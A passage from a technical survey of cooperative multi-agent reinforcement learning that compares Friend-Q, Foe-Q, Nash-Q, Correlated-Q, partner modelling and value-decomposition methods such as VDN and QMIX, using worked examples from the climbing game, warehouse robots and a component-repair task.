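| OAL, softmax exploration | 49 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-based learner with common order | 1 | 49 | 29 | 21 |
| R-max | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Surprisingly, the agents without a tie rule did better than those with one. Bab and Brafman explain that early mismatches act as extra exploration, because the team ends up playing joint actions that nobody chose. Later, the estimates for the optimal joint actions are rarely equal, so the agents seldom need a tie rule. This second point depends on the agents having identical values, since small differences between the estimates of separately trained networks would lead the agents to aim for different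 joint actions. The gap between 62 and 49 is less than two standard errors, so chance may account for some of it.

Having the agents explore at the same moments made no difference when each still picked its own random action. The deterministic version also chose which joint action to try, and it found the optimum in every run. The timing of exploration therefore seems to matter less than covering the joint actions systematically. OAL is proven to converge to the optimum in the limit, but with ε-greedy exploration it had reached the optimum in only about a quarter of the runs after 10 million rounds.

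The speed of learning depended on the exploration schedule. Bab and Brafman compared ε = 1/√t (slightly steeper in practice) with ε = 0.99998^t. After 100,000 rounds, ε is 0.3% on the first schedule and 13.5% on the second. After a million, it is 0.1% on the first and practically zero on the second. Deterministic Friend-Q needed about 7 million rounds to switch to the optimal route on the first schedule. It switched sooner on the second, which explores much more at the start.

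Game 2 resembles carrying the shelf. Two agents stand on either side of a heavy object, which moves only if both move in the same direction. Taking it to the upper left corner takes three steps and earns a reward of 27, or 9 per step. Taking it to the upper right corner takes eight steps and earns 80, or 10 per step. The agents start again after each delivery, so the upper right corner is slightly better. The game has 164 states, and each run lasted 30 million rounds.

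| Method | Better corner, 8 steps | Nearer corner, 3 steps | Nearer corner, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q, coordinated, 1/√t | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Friend-Q, coordinated, 0.99998^t | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Friend-Q, deterministic, 0.99998^t | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| OAL, ε-greedy | 0 | 54 | 46 |
| OAL, softmax exploration | 1 | 91 | 8 |
| R-max | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the methods with coordinated exploration reached the better corner reliably. Random movement finds the nearer corner first, and the agents then learn to go there. After that, they can find the other corner only if both explore at once. On the 1/√t schedule, two agents that explore separately do so at the same time only about 18 times in 30 million rounds. The deterministic agents made at least 50,000 exploratory moves together, an average of 12 for each of the 4,100 pairs of state and joint action. A common order over joint actions did not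 help with this problem because it affects only the agents' greedy choices. The results for Game 2 do not include the uncoordinated version.

Random transitions reduced the differences. Bab and Brafman also ran the games with moves that succeeded only 60% of the time and otherwise left the agent in place or moved it to another neighbouring cell. Uncoordinated and coordinated Friend-Q then performed almost equally well in Game 1, because the random moves provided some of the missing exploration.

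Full exploration can also waste time. In Game 3, agents on a 3 × 3 grid earn rewards for ending up next to each other, so they can do well without seeing most of the states. When moves always succeeded, Friend-Q learned to do so faster than R-max, which explored the whole grid first. In Game 4, with two to five players on a line of five cells, R-max earned the most reward per step for every team size, followed by Friend-Q and then OAL. Friend-Q and OAL still trailed R-max after millions more steps.

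### Partners that run a different algorithm

Bab and Brafman tested how the algorithms cope with unfamiliar partners by pairing different algorithms in the versions of Games 1 to 3 with unreliable moves. Friend-Q with OAL was the best pairing by a wide margin. It earned 4.7 per step in Game 1, compared with about 5 for agents using the same algorithm. The corresponding figures were 2.3 and 3.8 in Game 2, and 5.85 and 7.2 in Game 3.

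Pairs that included R-max did much worse. R-max plans a sequence of joint actions and relies on its partner to do its part, so a partner that explores on its own schedule disrupts the plan. Friend-Q doesn't plan this way and keeps learning from whatever joint actions occur. OAL adjusts to what its partner has been playing, so it can settle on whichever equilibrium Friend-Q favors. It was the only one of the three algorithms that did better with Friend-Q than with a copy of itself.

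Bab and Brafman recommend R-max when one designer controls all the agents, and Friend-Q when the partners' rules are unknown or there are too many states to recompute the values repeatedly. Tasks that need a DQN usually have too many states for R-max. But the evidence for Friend-Q's flexibility comes from three small games, and one of the two partners it was tested with was an algorithm designed to adapt.

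### Little evidence on deep Friend-Q

Only two experiments using Friend-Q with neural networks seem to have appeared between 2020 and 2026. Adams and colleagues found that Friend-Q scored far below joint-action DQN. They expected the gap to narrow with longer training but did not show this.

The other experiment may not be a test of Friend-Q. Wang and Wang (2023), in *A Novel Multi-Agent Deep RL Approach for Traffic Signal Control*, trained agents to set the lights at two, three or four simulated junctions, with six signal settings for each agent to choose from. With four junctions, their "Friend-DQN" learned a stable policy, independent DQN kept oscillating, and centralised DQN had not converged after 500 epochs. Wang and Wang attribute this to the number of action choices, which they give as 24 for Friend-DQN and 1,296 for centralised DQN.

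A Friend-Q network for four junctions needs 6⁴ = 1,296 outputs, the same as the centralised network, and each of the four agents needs its own network. The figure of 24 is 4 × 6, the total for four networks that each output values only for their own agent's actions. Wang and Wang also write that Friend-DQN and independent DQN have the same action space with two agents, and the loss they give doesn't include the joint action. Their results may be good for traffic control, but they don't show that values over joint actions caused the improvement.

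### A recipe for separate networks

The fixes that worked in tabular methods can carry over to networks, but their combined effect in a deep version is untested. Each one makes the method less decentralised.

| Repair | How to apply it | What the agents give up |
|---|---|---|
| Identical starting weights | Use the same architecture and random seed | One designer must build every agent |
| Observed partner actions | Each agent logs the joint action after every step | A sensor or radio link during training, though the log may arrive late |
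| Identical batches | Keep buffers of the same size and draw samples with a shared seed | Every agent must receive every record in the same order |
| Synchronised exploration | A shared random generator decides when to explore and which joint action to try | A common clock during training |
| Common order with a tolerance | Choose the lowest-numbered joint action within a small distance of the maximum | An agreement before training and nothing afterwards |

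The common order is a good first repair because it requires almost nothing, and synchronised exploration is a good second. In a large state space, the agents can't count tries in every state, so the shared generator can draw a random joint action, or the agents can count tries over groups of similar states. Shared seeds are the most fragile repair, because one lost record shifts the contents of one buffer and the two networks begin to diverge. Rounding differences between processors can have the same effect. The agents can correct this by copying one agent's weights to the others from time to time, which requires a lead agent and a link that can send a whole network's weights.

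With all the repairs in place, each agent separately trains the same joint-action DQN. If a central computer is available during training, it is simpler to train one network there and give each agent a copy. Friend-Q makes more sense for robots that can observe one another but must learn on the warehouse floor without a central computer.

One can test whether the agents agree by giving all the networks the same states and recording how often their best joint actions differ. When they differ, each agent plays its own part of the joint action its network prefers, and the networks' values for the resulting combination show how much the disagreement matters. If robot 1's network gives its preferred joint action a value of 10 and the combination a value of −20, the disagreement loses 30 by that network's estimate. If the two values are equal, the joint actions are tied and the disagreement is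 harmless.

A related check compares only the agents' highest values. Agents that share a reward should expect similar returns, so a large gap suggests that at least one agent's estimate is wrong. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, flag a starting state if the gap exceeds a threshold, set so that about one state in ten is flagged. They tested the method on networks that value only the agent's own actions, and counted an episode as a failure if its return was among roughly the lowest 5% for that team. In a task where one agent must guide another to a landmark, random starting states led to 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes, while a genetic search restricted to flagged states found 1,008 in 4,444. The check is not always reliable. In a three-agent task with a shared network, the agents did better from flagged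 states than from random ones.

In Friend-Q, the gap between the robots' highest values also does not show when they can choose different actions because of a near-tie. If robot 1 estimates the two sides of the pillar at 10.1 and 9.9 and robot 2 estimates them at 9.9 and 10.1, both have a highest value of 10.1 and the gap is zero, but they choose different sides and drop the shelf.

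## Allowing for partners who may not cooperate

A Friend-Q agent in the climbing game always plays a and expects 11. This works if its partner also aims for (a, a) and carries out its moves reliably. If the partner errs with probability e, playing b or c with equal chance, a earns 11 − 26e on average, or 8.4 when the partner errs one time in ten. Once the error rate passes about 35%, c becomes the better choice. If the partner runs different learning code and has settled on b, the agent gets −30 every time they play. A partner with a different reward may gain from the mismatch. Friend-Q doesn't recover from any of this, because its values for the joint actions are correct and the mistake is in its assumption about the partner.

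An agent can instead estimate what its partner does, prepare for the worst, or look for an equilibrium.

### Estimating the partner's behaviour

The joint-action learner of Claus and Boutilier counts its partner's past actions and treats the frequencies as probabilities, a rule that game theorists call fictitious play. Suppose agent 2 has played a twice, b five times and c three times. Agent 1's actions in the climbing game are then worth

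- a: 0.2 × 11 + 0.5 × (−30) + 0.3 × 0 = −12.8
- b: 0.2 × (−30) + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 0 = −2.5
- c: 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5

so it plays c. If agent 2 now switches to b for good, b is the best reply at once, but agent 1 needs 71 more observations before its counts favour b. With a window of the last ten moves, it needs at most ten.

Claus and Boutilier found that this knowledge of joint values brought little benefit over independent learning. Joint-action learners gained slightly in the matching game, but in the climbing game they drifted from (c, c) to (b, b), as independent learners do. In the penalty game, where the safe joint action (b, b) gives a reward of 2, both kinds of learner became less likely to reach a joint action worth 10 as the penalty for mismatching a and c grew. Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that both kinds almost surely settle on an equilibrium, though not necessarily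 the best one, if exploration declines suitably. Shoham and colleagues treat this result as a conjecture because the supporting argument is informal.

Joint values help more when the agent also uses them to decide what to explore. Claus and Boutilier proposed three ways to score actions for exploration. A softmax rule then turns the scores into action probabilities. The table shows the results for the climbing game, using the frequencies above.

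| Score for each of agent 1's actions | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: average payoff under the estimated frequencies | −12.8 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Optimistic: best possible payoff | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Weighted: best payoff times the chance that the partner plays the matching action | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Combined: half ordinary, half optimistic | −0.9 | 2.25 | 5.25 |

In a penalty game with a penalty of −10, agents using ordinary exploration sometimes settled on a reward of 10 and sometimes on 2. Optimistic exploration did poorly because two joint actions give 10 and the agents ignored the evidence about which one their partner preferred. Agents using the weighted or combined score reached 10 every time, and those using the combined score collected more reward during learning. These were preliminary tests on one small game. In the climbing game, the combined score is still highest for c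 at these frequencies.

Agents can also fail to coordinate even when they estimate each other's action frequencies accurately. Melo and Ribeiro point out that fictitious play can converge in beliefs without converging in behaviour. Suppose two agents receive 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 starts out expecting a, and agent 2 starts out expecting b. They play (a, b), each sees the action it did not expect, and both switch to (b, a). If they keep swapping, each correctly estimates that its partner plays a in half of the rounds, but they never match. One random move can end the cycle, so some exploration is essential.

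#### A deep partner model

A deep version replaces the counts with a second network that reads the state and outputs a probability for each of the partner's actions:

1. Store the state, the joint action, the reward and the next state, as in Friend-Q.
2. Train the partner network to reduce −log P̂(a₂ | s), which is large when the network gave a low probability to the action that the partner took.
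3. Train the Q-network over joint actions, averaging over the partner's predicted next action in the target.
4. Choose the action with the highest average value, or explore.

The Q-network can learn from the whole replay buffer, as in Friend-Q, but the partner network should learn mostly from recent steps, which serve as the window.

With six agents and five actions each, the average over partners' joint actions has 3,125 terms for each of the agent's own actions. Sampling partner actions from the predicted probabilities takes less computation but can miss rare disasters. For example, 20 draws will miss a mismatch that has a 2% chance about two times in three. Under partial observability, the model also has to infer what the partner has seen from the agent's own history.

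A partner that adapts deliberately can exploit an agent that relies on such a model. Suppose that robots from two companies meet at a narrow aisle. If both yield, each receives 2. If only one yields, it receives 1 and the other receives 3. If both push through, each receives 0. Shoham and colleagues use this game, known as chicken, to show that learning and teaching are inseparable. A robot that always pushes teaches a partner-modelling robot to yield, and then receives 3 each time while the modelling robot receives 1.

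### Preparing for the worst

Foe-Q protects against exploitation because its linear programme guarantees an average payoff of at least v against each action the partner could take. If the partner chooses at random, the payoff is a weighted average of these cases, so it can't fall below v either. With several partners, the agent treats them as one coordinated opponent and needs a constraint for every combination of their actions, which makes 3,125 constraints in a team of six with five actions each.

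The guarantee extends to multi-step games because the minimax value never changes by more than the largest change in any Q-value. Each update therefore multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, on average, so errors shrink toward zero. The argument uses only the agent's own values, so it holds whatever the partner's reward is. Littman recalls in ML Retrospectives that he couldn't prove convergence when he published the method, and later worked out the conditions with Csaba Szepesvári. The proof requires the agent to try every joint action in every state. Littman notes that an uncooperative opponent can prevent this by confining play to a small part of the game.

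Littman tested safety in 1994 with soccer on a 4 × 5 grid. He trained four policies for a million steps each, froze them, and then trained a new Q-learning opponent, the challenger, to beat each one. He also played them against a policy he had written by hand.

| Learner | Trained against | Games won against the hand-written policy | Games won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
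| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Independent Q-learning | Random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Independent Q-learning | Another independent learner | 76.3% | 0% |

A perfect minimax policy would win half its games against any challenger. Littman attributes the shortfall to too little training. The independent learners made predictable moves, which their challengers learned to block completely. The 76.3% was luck, because that policy happened to have a perfect defence against the hand-written one.

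#### The cost of caution in a team

In the climbing game, agent 1's safest policy is the mixture of a and c worked out earlier. Agent 2's safest policy is to always play c, which guarantees only 0. Together they average 4.36, compared with 11 for the best joint action and 5 for (c, c). Even if agent 2 always played a, so that agent 1 could earn 11 by playing a, Foe-Q would still play its mixture and earn 1.40.

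Foe-Q does even worse with the warehouse shelf. An enemy at the other end could drop the shelf by moving in any direction that the first robot doesn't choose. Far from the dock, matching moves are worth about the same in every direction, so the safest policy is to pick one of the five actions at random. Two robots that both do this choose the same action one step in five and almost always drop the shelf within a few steps.

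A designer can choose a milder assumption, in which the partner plays its part with probability 1 − δ and does the worst possible thing otherwise:

V₁(s′) = max over (a₁′, a₂′) of [ (1 − δ) Q₁(s′, a₁′, a₂′) + δ × min over a₂″ of Q₁(s′, a₁′, a₂″) ]

Setting δ = 0 gives Friend-Q, and δ = 1 gives Foe-Q without random choice. In the climbing game, a is worth 11 − 41δ and c is worth 6 − 6δ, so the agent switches to c when δ exceeds 1/7. With δ = 0.05, the worked target from earlier becomes 1 + 0.9 × 8.95 = 9.06. A DQN over joint actions can compute this target from its existing outputs without solving a linear programme. The method suits partners that share the goal but sometimes fail, since the designer can set δ from their observed error rate.

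### Looking for an equilibrium

Nash-Q is designed for a partner with its own reward, like the other company's robot. In the aisle, there is an equilibrium where agent 1 yields and agent 2 pushes, one where agent 1 pushes and agent 2 yields, and one where each chooses at random with equal probability. These are worth 1, 3 and 1.5 to agent 1, so after a reward of 1 and with γ = 0.9, its target is 1.9, 3.7 or 2.35. If each robot selects the equilibrium worth the most to it, both push and receive 0.

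The aisle game violates both conditions under which Nash-Q provably converges. No joint action is best for both robots, and in every equilibrium at least one robot loses if the other deviates. The original proof also had a gap. It relied on a lemma that each update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of Q-values closer together. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample to the lemma and repaired it with stronger assumptions.

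A contraction is hard to guarantee because a small change in the estimated values can cause a large change in the equilibrium value. Suppose two agents receive (5, 1) if both play a, (1, 5.01) if both play b, and nothing otherwise. A rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest total picks (b, b), worth 1 to agent 1. If learning lowers 5.01 to 4.99, the rule picks (a, a), worth 5 to agent 1, so a change of 0.02 in one estimate raises agent 1's value by 4.

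Nash-Q can still help in practice. Hu and Wellman found that agents in two grid games were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning. Both agents also did better when only one of them used Nash-Q than when neither did.

#### Correlated-Q

Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 2002, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated one. Imagine a traffic light that draws a joint action from a known distribution and shows each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying. For agent 1, this means that for every action a₁ and every alternative b₁,

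Σ p(a₁, a₂) × [ Q₁(a₁, a₂) − Q₁(b₁, a₂) ] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over agent 2's actions. Agent 2 has matching constraints. All of them are linear in the probabilities p, so a linear programme can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total value.

In the aisle, the light could choose "both yield", "only robot 1 pushes" and "only robot 2 pushes" with probability 1/3 each. A robot that sees "yield" knows that its partner is equally likely to yield or push, so it expects 1.5 from either action and has no reason to disobey. Each robot averages 2, compared with 1.5 when they randomise separately and collide a quarter of the time.

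The agents still have to agree on which correlated equilibrium to use, and Greenwald and colleagues proposed several rules for selecting one. Their simulations converged to equilibria that needed no correlation, but they did not prove convergence. Shoham and colleagues doubt that the signal a computed equilibrium relies on will be available when the agents act. In a cooperative game, choosing the equilibrium with the highest total value selects the best joint action, as Friend-Q does. The signal is then needed only to break ties, which a shared ordering of joint actions does more simply.

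#### Revising one action at a time

Agents can also avoid solving for an equilibrium at each state. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning* (2023) combines Q-learning with log-linear learning. In classical log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action using a softmax over its payoffs, while the others keep their actions fixed.

In the climbing game with known payoffs and a temperature of 1, this rule keeps two agents at (a, a) about 97% of the time in the long run. From (b, b), agent 1 moves to c with probability 27%, agent 2 then moves to a with probability 0.2%, and agent 1 then almost certainly moves to a. The payoffs in this sequence are 7, 6, 0 and 11, so the agents reach (a, a) without incurring the −30. The rule requires the agents to take turns and see each other's current actions.

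### Whether an equilibrium is a sensible goal

Shoham and colleagues object to using equilibrium in the update and as the measure of success. They argue that an equilibrium describes a point where learning could stop, but not how an agent should act before then, and that solving each state's one-step game does little to show how to play the whole multi-step game well. Most fundamentally, they question what problem Nash-Q solves. They say that someone designing a whole team doesn't need equilibria. Someone designing one agent needs the best learning strategy against the partners it is likely to meet, and they consider finding that strategy the right problem for AI. Their example is the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs trade in several linked markets. The entrants concentrated on forecasting prices, and none of their programs computed equilibria.

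Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008) report the objection in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but defend stability as half of a good learning goal because an agent that settles down is easier to analyse and makes learning easier for its partners. The other half is adaptation, which means maintaining performance as partners change. Since no algorithm can achieve both perfectly, they ask for bounds on each, and on performance during learning as well as at the end.

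This reply supports testing for convergence, but it is a weaker defence of Nash-Q as a training method, because Nash-Q adds overhead in cooperative games and has restrictive conditions in other games. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives these methods a more modest role, using them to compute an equilibrium rather than to model how self-interested agents would learn. Littman, looking back, also doubts that games with mixed goals can be meaningfully solved.

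Buşoniu and colleagues list more practical requirements for an agent whose partners are uncertain. It should earn near-best rewards against a chosen set of partners, a good reward alongside copies of itself, and a guaranteed minimum against everyone else. A designer can measure the first two directly and estimate the third as Littman did, by freezing the agent and training a challenger against it.

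### Who labels the partner, and what a mistake costs

In Friend-or-Foe Q-learning, the designer must label each other agent as a friend or a foe, and the algorithm never checks whether the label is correct. The table shows what agent 1 would earn in the climbing game under different assumptions.

| Agent 1's assumption | Its choice | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Worst case |
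|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Foe | a with probability 6/47, otherwise c | 1.40 | 1.40 | 4.36 | 1.40 |
| Accurate partner model | Best reply to the prediction | 11 | 7 | 5 | −30 if the partner switches |

Treating a foe as a friend can lose 31.40 compared with the safe policy, while treating a friend as a foe forgoes 9.60. If the partner will play either a or b, the friend label is the better choice only when the designer is more than 77% sure that the partner will play a. This balance depends on the game. In the simultaneous-capture tasks, where a mismatch brings no reward instead of a penalty, a mistaken friend label does little harm.

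During use, the agent can check the friend label by recording how often the partner plays its part of the preferred joint action. In the climbing game, if this rate falls below 77% and the partner otherwise plays b, the agent should stop playing a. It can switch to a partner model, or to Foe-Q if the partner seems to be reacting against it. A joint-action network trained with the friend target is only a starting point for Foe-Q, because its values for earlier states assume later cooperation. The friend and foe values are the same only at the last step of an episode.

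Some learners, such as M-Qubed (Crandall and Goodrich, 2010), do not need to be told whether a partner is a friend or a foe. M-Qubed balances best replies to the partner's observed behaviour with optimism and caution. Crandall and Goodrich proved that it is secure in every two-player repeated matrix game, and found in experiments that two copies learn to cooperate in many of them. It also did well in tournaments with 17 learning algorithms. These games have a fixed payoff table, so these results do not cover a DQN that must learn the values of many states.

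## Splitting the team value into per-agent values

Value decomposition has as few outputs as independent DQN, but it trains the agents' values together on the team's reward. Each agent then acts alone. The two best-known versions are value decomposition networks (VDN), which add up the agents' values, and QMIX, which combines them with a more flexible function. The drawback is that neither can represent every pattern of rewards.

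### Adding the agents' values

In VDN, agent i has a Q-network over its own actions that takes its own history hᵢ as input. The value of a joint action is the sum

Q_tot(**a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Training moves this sum towards a single Bellman target for the team:

y = r + γ [ max Q₁(h₁′, a₁′; θ⁻) + … + max Qₙ(hₙ′, aₙ′; θ⁻) ]

Each maximum runs over one agent's own actions. Suppose two warehouse robots took actions with estimated values of 2 and 3, and the target is 7. Independent DQN would push each robot's value towards 7. VDN compares 7 with the sum, 5, and corrects both networks for the same error of 2. If the values were stored in tables instead, with a learning rate of 0.1, they would rise to 2.2 and 3.2.

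Summing the per-agent values helps separate the agents' contributions. If two robots each deliver their own parcels and both receive the total reward, the partner's deliveries add noise to an independent learner's reward. In VDN, the partner's own value accounts for those deliveries.

The replay buffer stores every agent's observations and actions with the team reward, so training requires all of this data in one place. As in joint-action DQN, old records stay correct when a policy changes, but the mix of joint actions in the buffer still affects the fitted values.

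The separate values mean little by themselves. Adding 5 to all of robot 1's values and subtracting 5 from all of robot 2's leaves the sum and both robots' choices unchanged. In *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026) also criticize decomposition because per-agent values have no principled interpretation as value functions. Only the sum can be compared with the team's return to check for overestimation.

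### The consistency condition and QMIX

VDN can find the team's maximum by maximising each agent's value separately. This works because the team value satisfies a condition that the literature calls individual-global-max (IGM):

argmax Q_tot(**a**) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

The condition is that the agents' own best actions together form the joint action with the highest team value. A sum of per-agent values always meets it, because raising one term raises the total.

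QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network f that also reads the full state:

Q_tot(s, **a**) = f( Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ), s ), where ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

The restriction on the slope makes f monotonic, meaning that a higher value for one agent never lowers the team value. QMIX enforces it by allowing only non-negative weights on the agents' values. The target is

y = r + γ f( max Q₁(h₁′, a₁′), …, max Qₙ(hₙ′, aₙ′), s′; θ⁻ )

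For six agents with five actions each, computing the maximum team value takes 30 per-agent values and one pass through the mixing network, instead of a search over 15,625 joint actions. Flavin and Sen (2026) point out in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* that this saving also helps a single controller with several motors, which does not need decentralised execution.

After training, the mixing network is no longer needed. Each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own network, without using the full state or messages from other agents. The condition guarantees only that these actions together maximise the learned team value, so the agents can still choose a poor joint action if that value is wrong.

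A monotonic mix can represent some rewards that a sum can't. Suppose two robots receive 1 if both lift a shelf and 0 otherwise. A sum fitted with equal weight on all four joint actions predicts 0.75 when both lift, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. QMIX can represent this reward exactly. If each robot values lifting at 1 and waiting at 0, the function max(0, Q₁ + Q₂ − 1) gives the correct reward for every joint action. Both robots still lift under the sum, so its errors do no harm in this one-step task. In a longer task, the errors would enter the targets for earlier states.

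### What happens in the climbing game

If the data contain all nine joint actions of the climbing game equally often, the fitted sum for each joint action is the average payoff of agent 1's action, plus the average payoff of agent 2's action, minus the overall average of −3.44. For (c, c) this gives 3.67 + 1.67 + 3.44 = 8.78.

| Predicted value | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
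|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | −9.2 | −8.6 | −1.2 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −10.6 | −9.9 | −2.6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.8 |

Both agents therefore choose c, and the sum of their values predicts a reward of 8.8, but they receive 5. The best joint action, (a, a), is worth 11, but its sum is −9.2. In the earlier example, where the team receives 1 on reaching this game, VDN's target is 1 + 0.9 × 8.78 = 8.9. The joint-action target is 10.9, and a target based on the reward the team actually receives in this game would be 5.5.

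VDN's sum ranks each agent's actions by their average payoffs, as an independent learner does. This holds in any one-step game when the agents explore separately and the data come from their current policies. VDN therefore doesn't prevent relative overgeneralisation. As exploration falls, its agents can drift from (c, c) to (b, b), as independent learners do.

A monotonic mix can also lead agents to the wrong joint action. The monotonic table closest to the nine payoffs gives (c, c) its correct value of 5 and (a, a) only 4.25, with a mean squared error of 111. Another monotonic table correctly ranks (a, a) highest, with 11 for (a, a), 1.67 for the other three combinations of a and c, and −9.4 for everything involving b, but its error is 162. Minimising the loss under uniform data therefore leads to the worse joint action.

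In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the best QMIX run came close to that second table. It predicted 11.1 for (a, a), about 1.6 to 1.7 for the other combinations of a and c, and −9.5 for the rest. Few QMIX runs found this solution. The best VDN run settled on (c, b), for which it predicted 5.99 against a true payoff of 6, and it predicted −8.95 for (a, a).

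### Repairing one component or two

The same paper proves that a sum of per-agent values can also fail in a maintenance task. Two agents each decide whether to repair a failed component. A series system needs both components to work, and a parallel system needs only one. The table shows the parallel system, with the predictions of a sum fitted to all four joint actions equally. It uses repair costs of 50 and 30, from the first two components in the paper's benchmark, and a failure cost of 240, three times the total repair cost.

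| Joint action | True reward | Prediction of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Repair neither | −240 | −180 |
| Repair only component 1 | −50 | −110 |
| Repair only component 2 | −30 | −90 |
| Repair both | −80 | −20 |

Both agents choose to repair, which costs 80 when 30 would be enough. Agent 1's partner does nothing in half of the data, so repairing saves agent 1 an average of 240/2 − 50 = 70. For agent 2 the saving is 240/2 − 30 = 90. The savings are the same in a series system, where repairing both is correct, so a sum fitted to uniform data can't distinguish the two systems.

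The proof also shows that no monotonic mix can represent the parallel system exactly. For agent 1, repairing component 1 is better than doing nothing if agent 2 does nothing (−50 versus −240) but worse if agent 2 repairs (−80 versus −30). A monotonic mix must rank agent 1's two actions the same way in both cases.

An inexact fit can still give the right joint action the highest value, depending on the data. For each possible choice of joint action, the next table gives the smallest mean squared error that a monotonic fit can reach while giving that action the highest value. The last two rows use data from a team that mostly plays one joint action, with each agent independently taking a random action with probability 0.1.

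| Source of the data | Repair both | Only component 2 | Only component 1 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four joint actions equally often | 317 | 4,513 | 5,513 | 6,850 |
| Mostly repairing both | 147 | 106 | 179 | 105 |
| Mostly repairing only component 2 | 113 | 86 | 2,061 | 1,990 |

Uniform data strongly favour repairing both components. Once the team repairs both and explores little, its new data favour repairing only component 2 or repairing neither, almost equally. If the team switches to repairing only component 2, its new data support that choice. If it switches to repairing neither, its new data favour repairing both again, so the team can cycle between repairing both and repairing neither.

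The sum behaves similarly. When the partner repairs 95% of the time, agent 1 does better by doing nothing than by repairing (−40.5 against −78.5), and so does agent 2 (−59.5 against −77.5). If both stop repairing at once, the system fails. If agent 1 stops first, agent 2 has a reason to keep repairing, and the team settles on the cheapest solution. A replay buffer mixes early, nearly uniform data with later data, so its size and the exploration schedule can change the outcome.

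### Which one-step games a factorisation can represent

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) ran an early systematic test in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small networks on one-step games for six agents, using 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random. Some networks learned a sum of single-agent values, as in VDN. Others learned a sum of values for groups of two or three agents, with one value for each combination of a group's actions. The baseline was a joint network with one output per joint action.

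The table shows how much reward the team loses by choosing the joint action that each network rates highest, averaged over ten runs.

| Game and best reward | What the team must do | Sum of single values | Sum over all pairs | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, 3 | Split evenly between two actions | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Platonia dilemma, 6 | Have exactly one agent send a message | 6 | 6 | 0 |
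| Six-agent climbing game, 6 | All choose the risky action | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Six-agent penalty game, 6 | All choose the same one of two good actions | 3 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Aloha, 6 | Transmit without interfering with neighbours | 6 | 0 | 0 |

This climbing game is milder than the two-agent one, since a failed attempt at the risky action gives 0 instead of −30. Networks that summed values over pairs of agents found the best joint action, but those that used groups of three gave that action a large negative value, so larger groups don't always help. The joint network failed because it did not learn the values of all 729 joint actions in the training time allowed. In a firefighting task where only agents near the same house affect each other, even summing single-agent values gave about 700 of the 779 optimal choices, and using pairs gave them all.

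In the Platonia dilemma, summing per-agent values can lead to the worst joint action. With uniform data, an agent that sends the message receives an average of 6 × 1/32 = 0.19, because the team is rewarded only if all five partners stay silent. An agent that stays silent receives 6 × 5/32 = 0.94, so all six stay silent and receive nothing.

Castellini and colleagues sampled joint actions uniformly to measure the whole reward table, so their results don't show how a team trained with epsilon-greedy exploration would behave. If agent 1 usually sends and the others usually stay silent, a sum of per-agent values fitted to those data keeps agent 1 sending and the others silent. Any joint action can be the best one under some sum, so a sum that can't represent the table can still select the right joint action.

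*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a payoff table monotonic if every pair of an agent's actions has a fixed order, meaning that one action is at least as good as the other whatever the partners do. Monotonic methods easily find the optimum in such tables. They sometimes find it when only some pairs have a fixed order, and they struggle when most pairs do not. In the climbing game, no two actions of either agent have a fixed order.

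Before choosing a method, a designer with a simulator can restore a state, try two actions for one agent against each of several partner actions, and record whether the better action changes. If it often changes by a large margin in important states, a sum or a monotonic mix is risky. In a multi-step task, the test should compare returns over the following steps, because immediate rewards leave out an action's later effects.

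### Representing more

**Dropping the restriction.** The mixing network can be left unrestricted, so that it can fit any table. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows that with uniform data this can fail even when the fit is perfect, because the mixing network can compensate for agents that rank their own actions wrongly. With epsilon-greedy data, however, the paper's unrestricted version of QMIX consistently found the best joint action in a difficult matrix game and outperformed monotonic methods on larger tasks.

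Their explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They argue that when agents act almost greedily, a perfect fit with the wrong greedy actions is an unstable saddle point, from which training escapes. But the loss is a weighted sum of squares, so a perfect fit, where the loss is zero, is a minimum and can't be a saddle point of that loss. With an unrestricted mix, the agents' separate choices may also fail to maximise the team value, which makes the maximum harder to compute. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested SARSA-style targets, which use the next action actually taken instead of the maximum.

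**Weighting the loss.** Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mix but gives some joint actions less weight in the loss. Its optimistic version applies hysteretic learning to the team value by giving low targets less weight, and it shares hysteretic learning's weakness when rewards are random. Another version uses a second, unrestricted network to estimate which joint actions are good.

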